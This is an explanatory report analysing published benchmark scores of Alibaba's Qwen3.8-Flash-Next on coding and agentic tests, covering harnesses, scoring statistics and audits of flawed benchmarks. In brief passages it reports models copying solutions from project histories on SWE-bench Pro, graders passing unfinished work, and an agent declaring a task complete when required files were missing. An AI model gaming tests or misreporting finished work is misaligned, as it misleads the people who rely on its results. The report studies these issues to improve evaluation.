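# Benchmark results of Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on coding and agentic tasks

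## The two Flash models and how agent benchmarks are scored

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Flash-Next for short) is a large language model from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It takes text, images and video as input and produces text. Alibaba released it on 26 August 2026 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The same day, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Flash, a production version that runs on Alibaba's servers. Most of the scores Alibaba published at launch are for Flash-Next on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

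### Release, naming and successors

Flash-Next previews the architecture of Qwen4, the next model family. Qwen wanted to give developers time to prepare for it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, compares the release to Qwen3-Next, which previewed the design of Qwen3.5. Qwen dates Qwen3-Next to September 2025 and Qwen3.5 to February 2026.

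The hosted Flash builds on Flash-Next and adds features for production use. In the model card that accompanies the weights, which the Hugging Face user SautronH20 reproduces in *Lexia.V0.05*, Alibaba describes Flash as the "official version" with built-in tools and a one-million-token context window by default. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Flash-Next has a native window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to a million by rescaling how the model encodes positions, though Alibaba warns that the usual way of doing this can hurt performance on shorter texts. On the hosted model's product page, *qwen3.8-flash*, Alibaba Cloud lists the million-token window as native. The hosted model can also search the web, but only in two of the six regions where Alibaba offers the model.

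Flash-Next's weights are free to download, but Qwen's licence requires separate permission for commercial use by companies that sell access to language models or sell AI assistants for coding or office work.

Press coverage confused the two names from the first evening. *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), gave the open model's parameter counts and its 262,144-token window under the name Qwen3.8-Flash. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) used the same name for the downloadable model. The mix-up matters most in 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), which credits "Qwen3.8-Flash" with a lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of 9.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, and 22.5 points on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone. Both leads are Flash-Next's scores in the model card minus Claude's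 (62.5 minus 53.4, and 84.5 minus 62.0), not separate measurements.

Neither the model card nor the product page lists a separate score for the hosted Flash. Because the two models share ancestry, it probably performs much like Flash-Next on tasks that use neither the longer window nor the built-in tools, but Alibaba could have trained the hosted version further.

Alibaba has since begun releasing the full Qwen4 family. It opened a limited preview of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 11 November 2026 and made it generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. A much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed with open weights on 4 December. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input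 and million-token context* (2026).

智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) describes that release as the first open Qwen4 model and reports Alibaba's own comparison, in which it beats Flash-Next on six of twelve tests with half as many active parameters. It scores 61.8 against Flash-Next's 58.7 on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE 1.1, but only 16.1 against 27.1 on another, FrontierCode-AA 2.0.

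### What the parameter counts mean

Alibaba describes Flash-Next as a model with 125 billion parameters (125B), of which 6B are active for each token. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each of the 48 layers contains 512 small sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a router picks ten of these experts, and one further expert always runs. Each token therefore passes through only about 5% of the main model's weights.

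The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token needs, while the total number determines how much memory the model occupies. A user still has to store all 125B parameters because the next token may use different experts. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) that he ran the model on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine, using heavily compressed copies of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. Alibaba's launch tables don't include scores for compressed copies like these.

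Two more components are not counted in the 125B. The larger is an n-gram embedding table with 51B parameters. An n-gram is a short run of tokens, here two or three. As the model processes text, it looks up the latest pair and triple in the table and mixes the stored vectors into its second layer. The card lists 20 million entries and an internal width of 2,560 numbers, which multiply to 51.2 billion and account for the table's size. The lookup depends only on tokens already in the text, so the system can determine in advance which entries it will need. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues at Qwen, describes using this to keep the table in the computer's ordinary memory, off the accelerator chip, and fetch entries while the first layer is still running. The table adds stored knowledge with very little extra computation.

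The other component is a 4B module for multi-token prediction. It drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the draft and accepts the tokens that fit. In principle, this affects the speed of the output but not its quality.

All the parameters add up to 180B. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* counts only the main model and the table, which gives 176B. Similarly, the name Qwen4-35B-A3B gives 35B, but Qwen lists that model at 57B in total. Comparisons of model size therefore depend on which parameters are counted.

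Alibaba's launch tables compare Flash-Next with four other models. The sizes below come from the copy of the model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, which has the same score tables that SautronH20 reproduces.

| Model | Main parameters | Active per token | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | Alibaba's smaller open-weight model of 14 August 2026, which uses all its weights for every token |
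| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397B | 17B | Alibaba's larger model from the previous generation |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 284B | 13B | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, absent from the table of image and video tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | Not given | Not given | A closed model from the US company Anthropic; "Max" apparently refers to its highest effort setting |

Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's latest model at the time. The launch-day report in 凤凰网 describes Flash-Next's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, which Alibaba's tables do not include.

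### One test run, from task to grade

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an existing program. The tester prepares an isolated environment with a copy of the code and gives the model a written description of the bug. The model can only generate text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and instructions, runs the actions it requests and returns the results.

A run then proceeds in a loop. The model might first issue a command to list the files. The harness executes the command and appends the output to the conversation. The model then issues a command to open a file, and a few steps later it edits a line and runs the program's tests. If one fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries something else. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. Alibaba's main coding tests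 used a context window of 256K tokens, and command output alone can fill much of that in a long run.

The last step is grading. For a bug fix, the tester usually runs a set of tests that the model has not seen, and the attempt passes if the repaired program passes them. For other tasks, a grader can inspect the final state of a phone or a file system, or have a second language model judge the result. Alibaba used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge for Vision2Web, a test of building websites from visual designs.

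The harness affects the score, so a benchmark result describes a model and a harness together. One harness may cut off long outputs that another passes on in full. For DeepSWE 1.1, Alibaba used two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and reported the higher score. Flash-Next scored higher with mini-SWE-agent, so a developer who uses it in Claude Code should expect somewhat worse performance than the published figure. The harness can also prevent shortcuts. In NL2Repo-Bench, the model has to write a whole code repository from a description, and Alibaba blocked commands that would have downloaded the finished one.

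### From single runs to a score

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@3 is the share it solves in at least one of three attempts, so it can never be lower than the average pass rate over those same attempts. How much higher it is depends on the model's consistency. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt has an expected pass@1 of 50% and an expected pass@3 of $1-(1-0.5)^3$, or 87.5%. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who will run a job once and rely on the result, while pass@3 suits a user who can easily check several attempts and keep the one that works.

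Some benchmarks also give partial credit, for instance when an agent completes four of a task's six requirements. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, Flash-Next earns full marks on 19.4% of tasks. Its score with partial credit is 52.3, which is not a success rate because it includes credit for tasks the agent only partly completed.

The two kinds of score can be hard to tell apart in a table. For ClawEval-MM, a test of tool use with images, Alibaba lists both pass@3 and an "average score" over three trials. Qwen3.7-Plus has a pass@3 of 57.4 and an average score of 60.1. If the average counted only passes and failures, it could not exceed pass@3, since a task that fails three times adds nothing to either. The average must therefore include partial credit.

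Repeated attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. Alibaba used a temperature of 1.0 for DeepSWE and both of its SWE-bench tests, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. At that setting, one different word early in a run can send the agent to a different file and change the rest of the run.

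Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much text the model generates to think before it answers or acts. Flash-Next offers low, medium and xhigh (the default). Alibaba does not state in its launch tables or their notes which effort it used for the Qwen models. It presumably used the default, since a company presenting a new model has little reason to choose a weaker setting. The scores are best read as results at high effort, which low or medium may not match.

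### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of equally hard ones would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula assumes that the model passes each task independently with probability $p$. The result on one task has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging over $n$ tasks divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of that, so for a score of 70% on 100 tasks it is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} \approx 0.046$, or about 4.6 points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the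 standard error, because scores between zero and full marks vary less than passes and failures with the same average.

Repeating each task averages out the randomness of individual runs, but it doesn't correct for the selection of tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many problems of a kind the model handles well, the score will stay inflated no matter how many times each task is run.

For DeepSWE, Alibaba reported the better of two harness results, which biases the score slightly upward. If both harnesses were equally good and their errors independent, the higher score would exceed the true value by 0.56 standard errors on average, or 2.6 points in the 100-task example. But the errors are correlated because both harnesses run the same tasks, so the actual bias is smaller.

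Comparing two models seems at first to make matters worse, because both scores carry error. Take 75% and 70% on 100 tasks each. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, the five-point gap would have a standard error of 6.3 points. But models in one table normally face the same tasks, and a task that both solve or both fail says nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the first model solves and $c$ the share that only the second solves. The gap is $b-c$, with a standard error of

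$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the first model solves ten tasks that the second fails, and the second solves five that the first fails, the error falls to 3.8 points, which is still too large to confirm a five-point lead. This calculation requires results for each task, but Alibaba's model card gives only the totals, without error ranges.

Qiu and other Qwen researchers trained five versions of one model with different training settings and scored each version once. The three best averaged 60.55, 60.10 and 60.06 over seven tests, and the researchers said differences of that size were probably evaluation noise. Small gaps on agent benchmarks call for at least as much caution, because their long runs leave more room for chance. The standard error also leaves out the shift in scores when a harness suits one model better than another, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that shift.

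## Coding results

Alibaba's launch tables contain six coding tests. In four, an agent works in a project's code repository. LiveCodeBench v6 consists of contest problems, each solvable with a single program, and in Vision2Web an agent builds websites from pictures of the finished pages. Flash-Next has the highest score on five of the six tests and comes second to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 on NL2Repo-Bench.

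| Benchmark | Tasks | Flash-Next | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | 58.7 | – | 54.4 | 42.2 | 16.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 81.0 | 77.5 | – | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Not given | 91.9 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
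| Vision2Web | 193 | 64.0 | – | – | 62.9 | 42.1 |

The scores come from Unsloth's copy of the model card, and a dash means that Alibaba gave no score. The task counts come from papers and pages about the benchmarks. The SWE-bench Pro count covers only the public tasks.

Alibaba used the Claude Code harness for SWE-bench Pro, NL2Repo-Bench and Vision2Web, and mini-SWE-agent for SWE-bench Multilingual. Only the DeepSWE scores use the better of these two harnesses for each model, so the choice of harness may favour Flash-Next on some benchmarks and disadvantage it on others.

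### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) builds each task from a change that programmers made to a real project. The model receives the code from just before the change, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and any function or class names that the tests expect. It must produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original change and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

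Researchers at the data company Scale AI collected 1,865 tasks and published 731 of them, from 11 projects. The original programmers' solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. To reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training, the researchers chose public projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons, but it is still online, so models could have been trained on it.

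Of the 1,865 tasks, 276 come from private code that the researchers bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The private code may be harder, or the models may have memorized parts of the public projects. Either way, a company shouldn't expect a public score like Flash-Next's 62.5 to carry over to its own code.

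Several audits have found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The most thorough is OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates it to 8 July 2026, seven weeks before Flash-Next's release. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then examined each one, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

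These faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so a working solution fails. Others barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI's engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, a little over a quarter of those they considered broken. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also found more unfair failures than unfair passes, with 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed) and 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) in its own audit.

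An earlier audit of 100 random tasks reached the opposite conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that weak tests were the most common problem. In one task, the model has to let users register without an email address, but the tests always supply one, so they never check this. Another task, from a project called flipt, has an error in its answer key. The project's programmers made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests expect that behavior, so a correct solution fails. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

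Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Alibaba's notes describe a safeguard against copying for NL2Repo-Bench but none for SWE-bench Pro.

Alibaba corrected what it calls problematic tasks before testing, but did not list them or say how many there were. The corrections probably make its scores a better measure of ability. They also make the scores hard to compare with results published elsewhere, such as the 79.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 67.7 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026).

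### The 9.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6

The 9.1-point lead that Chinese press reported at launch is based on scores from different versions of the tasks. Alibaba ran Flash-Next and the other models on the corrected tasks in Claude Code, but for Opus 4.6 it used the officially published score of 53.4, which comes from the original tasks and the publisher's own choice of harness and settings.

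Sampling error can't explain a lead this large. Even if the two models had faced unrelated sets of 731 tasks, the gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and 9.1 is 3.5 times that. The difference in conditions might explain it, though. Suppose that a share $u$ of the original tasks rejected every correct solution, and that Opus would have solved those tasks at its usual rate if their tests had worked. Its score on the corrected benchmark would then be

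$$\frac{53.4}{1-u}$$

This reaches 62.5 when $u$ is 14.6%, or about 107 tasks. The LessWrong commenter's estimate of unsolvable tasks starts at 15%.

The calculation favors Opus because it assumes that Alibaba repaired every such task and leaves out any repairs that made weak tests stricter, which would lower the score. Still, the corrections alone could plausibly account for most of the lead.

Three other tests offer a fairer comparison, since nothing in Alibaba's notes suggests that it took Opus's scores from elsewhere. Flash-Next leads Opus by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 3.1 on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on NL2Repo-Bench. These results suggest that the two models are about level in coding, with Flash-Next perhaps slightly ahead. Running Opus 4.6 on the corrected tasks in Claude Code, which should suit Opus because it is Anthropic's own harness, would settle how the two compare on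 SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Multilingual

SWE-bench Multilingual has the same format as SWE-bench Pro. The model receives an existing project and a description of what is wrong or missing, and must produce a patch that passes the tests. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes 300 tasks in languages including Java, Go, Rust, Ruby and PHP, but not Python. The original SWE-bench used only Python projects, so the multilingual version tests whether a model's skill extends to other languages.

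With 300 tasks, Flash-Next's score of 81.0 has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Its 7.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is roughly twice the standard error of the gap, which would be 3.4 points if the two scores were independent and is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. Its 3.5-point lead over Opus 4.6 is about one standard error.

Alibaba used mini-SWE-agent for every model here. If Qwen3.8-27B or Opus works better in Claude Code, a developer who uses that harness would see a smaller lead. The audits described above did not cover this benchmark, but its design is similar, so it could have the same kinds of faults.

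### DeepSWE 1.1

Datacurve built DeepSWE to avoid some of SWE-bench Pro's weaknesses. Its tasks are new features and fixes for active open-source projects, but Datacurve wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. The benchmark has 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, and the research group Epoch AI counts 91 repositories across them. One example on the benchmark's front page, *DeepSWE*, is to add functions that compare, patch and merge XML documents to a Go library. Another is to change a program that runs WebAssembly code so that it saves a record of its state when that code crashes.

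The agent receives the project and a short instruction, and works in an isolated environment without internet access. When it finishes, it commits its changes to the project's history. The grader copies only the committed changes into a clean environment and runs hidden tests there. These tests check how the program behaves, so the agent can choose its own names and structure. Each attempt either passes or fails. On the public leaderboard, an attempt that runs out of time or exceeds the context window counts as a failure.

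Version 1.1 introduced the clean grading environment. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the new version also deletes any later project history, so an agent cannot look up an answer there, and removes some tests that gave inconsistent results. Most of the ten model configurations run on both versions changed by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose by 9.1, so the same model at the same setting can score quite differently on the two versions.

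The June 2026 leaderboard for version 1.1 lists Claude Fable 5 at 70%, GPT-5.5 at 67%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 59% and GPT-5.4 at 52%, each at its best effort setting. All four ran in mini-SWE-agent, as did Flash-Next, which scored 58.7. The shared agent makes this one of the better comparisons between Alibaba's figures and outside ones, and the scores give some support to press reports that placed Flash-Next close to Opus 4.8. But Alibaba ran its own test, and its time limits may have differed.

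The leaderboard's error margins, such as ±2 points for Opus 4.8, cover only the variation between runs. The choice of these 113 tasks adds a standard error of about 4.6 points to a score near 59%. Flash-Next's 4.3-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is therefore too small to show which model is better.

Alibaba doesn't give the number of runs behind its DeepSWE scores, but Flash-Next's 58.7% can't come from a single run of each task, because that would mean passing 66.3 of 113 tasks. Three runs of each task would fit all three Qwen scores, with 199 passes in 339 attempts for Flash-Next, 143 for Qwen3.8-27B and 56 for Qwen3.7-Plus. If Alibaba ran each task three times, luck in individual runs affects these scores less than it would with a single run.

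DeepSWE also has faults. Kim (2026, *Auditing DeepSWE*) ran the reference solutions from DeepSWE's first version through their own graders. All 113 failed at first because Kim's test machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The cause could have been a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in other software that the task depends on.

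The leniency of DeepSWE's graders is a larger problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set aside seven tasks whose reference solutions didn't pass reliably on their system. For each of the other 106, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution and graded what was left. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still earned full marks. Some of the passes counted in the 58.7%, and in every other model's score, may therefore be for unfinished work. The share is not necessarily a third, because a model benefits only if it leaves out a part that the grader doesn't check. Zhang and colleagues still rate DeepSWE's graders as the strongest official ones they examined.

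### Why Qwen3.8-27B ties on one test and trails on the other

Flash-Next beats Qwen3.8-27B by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 16.5 on DeepSWE. The SWE-bench Pro gap is well within sampling error. If Alibaba ran each of the 731 public tasks once, Flash-Next solved 457 and Qwen3.8-27B solved 451. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the gap between them would have a standard error of 2.5 points if the models had been tested on unrelated sets of tasks.

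The shared tasks bring that figure down. If only one of the two models solved the task in 10% of cases, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.008^2}{731}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points, which is still larger than the gap. For a six-task lead to reach two standard errors, the models could disagree on at most eight tasks, seven in favour of Flash-Next and one against. Two different models sampled at a temperature of 1.0 would almost certainly disagree on many more. On this test they are tied.

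The 16.5-point gap on DeepSWE, by contrast, is unlikely to be due to luck in the selection of tasks. It is 2.5 times the standard error of 6.6 points, which is calculated by treating the tasks as unrelated. The true standard error is probably smaller because the models share tasks.

DeepSWE's tasks are much larger, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines of code, compared with Datacurve's figure of 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Size alone does not explain the result, because if a large task were just several small ones in a row, two models that tie on small tasks would also nearly tie on large ones.

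Large tasks also require skills that small ones barely test, such as planning the work, keeping separate parts of a program consistent and noticing an early mistake many steps later. SWE-bench Pro's instructions spell out requirements and often the expected names. DeepSWE's are about half as long, so the agent has to make more of the design decisions itself. These seem the most likely reasons for the difference, though neither benchmark isolates them.

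Memorized solutions may also affect the scores. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve argues that SWE-bench Pro's problems, and often their exact solutions, are already in the training data of leading models. If both Qwen models had seen the same solutions, the gap between their scores would understate the gap between their abilities. DeepSWE's solutions were new when the benchmark came out on 26 May 2026, but Datacurve published them with the tasks so that reviewers could check them. Flash-Next came out three months later, in August. Nothing suggests that Alibaba trained on the solutions, but the tasks' novelty protects less against leaks for Flash-Next than it did for models released in May.

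Broken tasks account for very little of the contrast. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks gave both models the same result regardless of ability, excluding them would widen the gap only from 0.8 to 1.1 points.

The harness could explain more of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's coding leads over Qwen3.8-27B. Its two largest leads are on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, the tests where it had access to mini-SWE-agent. On DeepSWE, each model's score is the higher of its results with two harnesses, and Flash-Next scored higher with mini-SWE-agent. In the three rows where both models had to use Claude Code, including SWE-bench Pro, Flash-Next leads by 0.8, 5.8 and 1.1 points.

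Evidence on the size of such effects is mixed. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2 and 40.2 in three different harnesses. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 16.5 on building complete websites in Claude Code but 34.1 in the OpenHands harness. Datacurve compared mini-SWE-agent with the model companies' own harnesses and concluded that it did at least as well, but Kim points out that this comparison used ten tasks with one run each. Alibaba could help clarify the size of the effect for Flash-Next by publishing the model's lower DeepSWE score, which came from Claude Code.

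The older models' results suggest that the tasks matter as well. Qwen3.7-Plus is only 6.7 points behind Flash-Next on SWE-bench Pro, and it beats Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Multilingual. But it scores just 16.5 on DeepSWE, although Alibaba also gave it the better of two harnesses. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored only 8% on the first version of DeepSWE in May, while Alibaba measured 54.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Companies may have since improved at training models for long agent runs, and SWE-bench Pro would show less of that improvement.

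### NL2Repo-Bench

In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent starts with an empty folder and a document that describes a Python library. It has to write the whole library, including the files needed to install it. The documents average 18,800 tokens and cover the library's purpose, its expected folder structure and how its functions behave. The 104 tasks are based on real open-source libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. Annotators wrote each document from the library's code and used software to help check that it covered every function the tests use.

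The score is the average share of the original libraries' tests that the agent's versions pass, so Flash-Next's 48.1 does not mean that it built 48% of the libraries correctly. In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 40% but passed every test for only three or four of the 104 libraries. Alibaba does not report how many libraries Flash-Next completed.

Larger libraries are much harder. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 55.3% of the tests for libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 21.4% for those of 4,000 lines or more. GPT-5 scored 21.7%, and in about 84% of its runs it never signalled that it had finished, often because it stopped to wait for a reply when there was no user. A low score can therefore reflect a habit of asking for confirmation as well as weak programming.

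Because the libraries are public, an agent with internet access could download the finished product and submit it. The benchmark set no extra limits on the tools that agents could use. Alibaba blocked downloads of the libraries through "pip install" and "git clone", the usual ways to obtain a Python package or a repository. This makes Alibaba's scores more trustworthy but less comparable with those from unrestricted runs. No command filter can stop a model from reproducing code that it remembers from training.

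DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 leads this test with 54.2, 6.1 points above Flash-Next. The standard error of that gap is at most about 6.9 points if the tasks are treated as unrelated. Partial credit and shared tasks should make it much smaller, so DeepSeek may be better at this kind of work, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it. Flash-Next's half-point lead over Opus 4.6 is negligible.

Newer and larger models score higher still. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6-sol and 55.9 for Qwen3.8-Max.

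### LiveCodeBench v6

LiveCodeBench tests a much narrower skill. The model reads a programming-contest problem and writes a program to solve it. It doesn't have to understand an existing project or, in the usual form of the test, make a long series of tool calls. He and colleagues group LiveCodeBench with tests that mainly check whether code works in isolation. Alibaba lists it under general abilities, apart from its agentic coding tests.

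The name LiveCodeBench refers to the continuing addition of new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains that these additions are meant to limit contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test problems during training. Version 6 is a fixed release, so models trained after its publication may have seen its problems.

All five models score between 88.8 and 91.9, so the test barely distinguishes them. Alibaba doesn't say how many problems it used, but even with 1,000, Flash-Next's score would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and it leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 by 1.3. The test's limits are clear from DeepSWE, where Qwen3.7-Plus trails Flash-Next by 42.2 points, compared with 2.3 on contest problems.

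### Vision2Web

Vision2Web measures whether an agent can turn a visual design into a working website. Its 193 tasks have three levels:

- For 100 static pages, the agent receives pictures of one page as it should look on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone.
- For 66 interactive sites, it receives pictures of several pages and a description of how they connect.
- For 27 complete websites, it also receives a requirements document and has to build the parts that store and process data.

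The agent must deliver a site that runs. A vision-language model then compares each page with the design, block by block, and gives it a visual score. For the two harder levels, a second AI agent also clicks through the site along a set route and records which functions work. Alibaba averaged the results of the three levels. If it weighted them equally, each complete website counts almost four times as much as a static page, and the score depends heavily on just 27 tasks.

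He and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade the sites' appearance and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V to test the sites' functions. GLM-4.6V agreed with human annotators on 218 of 250 checks (87.2%). Gemini 3 Pro's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with human rankings, compared with 0.78 between human annotators. The grades are therefore useful but noisy, and errors may be more common on some kinds of site than others.

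He and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4, the judge that Alibaba chose, and three other models as visual judges on the same websites. The scores varied between judges, but all four ranked the tested systems in the same order. Alibaba's ranking of the Qwen models is therefore more reliable than the score of 64.0. That score is not comparable, for example, with Claude Opus 4.5's average of 49.7 over the three levels in Claude Code, because a different judge graded the original experiments.

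Flash-Next leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 21.9 points, far more than the likely noise. Its 1.1-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is too small to mean much, since the choice of tasks alone could give a score near 64 a standard error of up to four points with equal weights for the three levels. Using Claude Code may also have lowered both models' scores. Most models from companies other than Anthropic did better in OpenHands in the original experiments, so the Qwen models might too.

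## Tool use and operating phones and computers

In the coding tests, the agent works mainly with program files and a command line. Alibaba also tested Flash-Next on tasks that involve email, spreadsheets, videos, phones and desktop software. In some of these tasks, the agent calls tools, which are functions, such as "send email", that the model can use. In others, it receives screenshots and responds by tapping, clicking and typing.

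| Benchmark | Tasks | Flash-Next | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified (pass@1) | 108 | 73.5 | – | 70.3 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| ClawEval-MM (pass@3) | 101 | 64.4 | 52.5 | – | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| ClawEval-MM (average score) | 101 | 60.4 | 54.7 | – | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 84.5 | 62.0 | – | 81.9 | 81.0 |
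| OSWorld 2.0 (full completion, %) | 108 | 19.4 | – | – | 19.4 | 2.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 108 | 52.3 | – | – | 48.0 | 21.5 |
| RecreationBench | Not given | 49.9 | – | – | 47.1 | 30.2 |

These scores also come from the model card that Unsloth reproduces. Flash-Next has the highest score in every row except full completion on OSWorld 2.0, where it ties for first. The card's notes don't give a harness, temperature or step limit for any of these five tests, so outsiders can't repeat the runs exactly.

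### Toolathlon Verified

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications, including Google Calendar, the note-taking service Notion and the course-management system Canvas. The agent uses these applications through 604 tools, most of which follow the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software. For each task, the agent can access only the applications the task needs, but it gets all of their tools. There are about 70 on average, many of them irrelevant to the task.

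Two-thirds of the tasks start from a prepared situation, such as a full inbox or a course with dozens of students. The instructions are short and leave out details that the agent can find. In one task, the agent has to update a researcher's home page after a paper is accepted, without being told which files to change. When the agent finishes, a script written for that task compares the result with the correct one. The script gives no partial credit, and no language model acts as a judge.

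In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of ten saved versions of a model and upload it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also had to complete a table of 15 benchmark results in the model's README file. The agent searched the folders for results and found none, so it had to run the evaluation script on each version. Three of the 15 benchmarks crashed because of errors that Li and colleagues had planted, so the agent read the scripts and obtained the missing scores another way. Its first upload failed because the address lacked a username, so it looked up the username, tried again and succeeded.

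The agent declared the task complete after 47 tool calls. It had picked the right version, but the run failed because the agent hadn't uploaded the images that the README needed. Its first file listing had included a folder called "figures", which presumably held the images.

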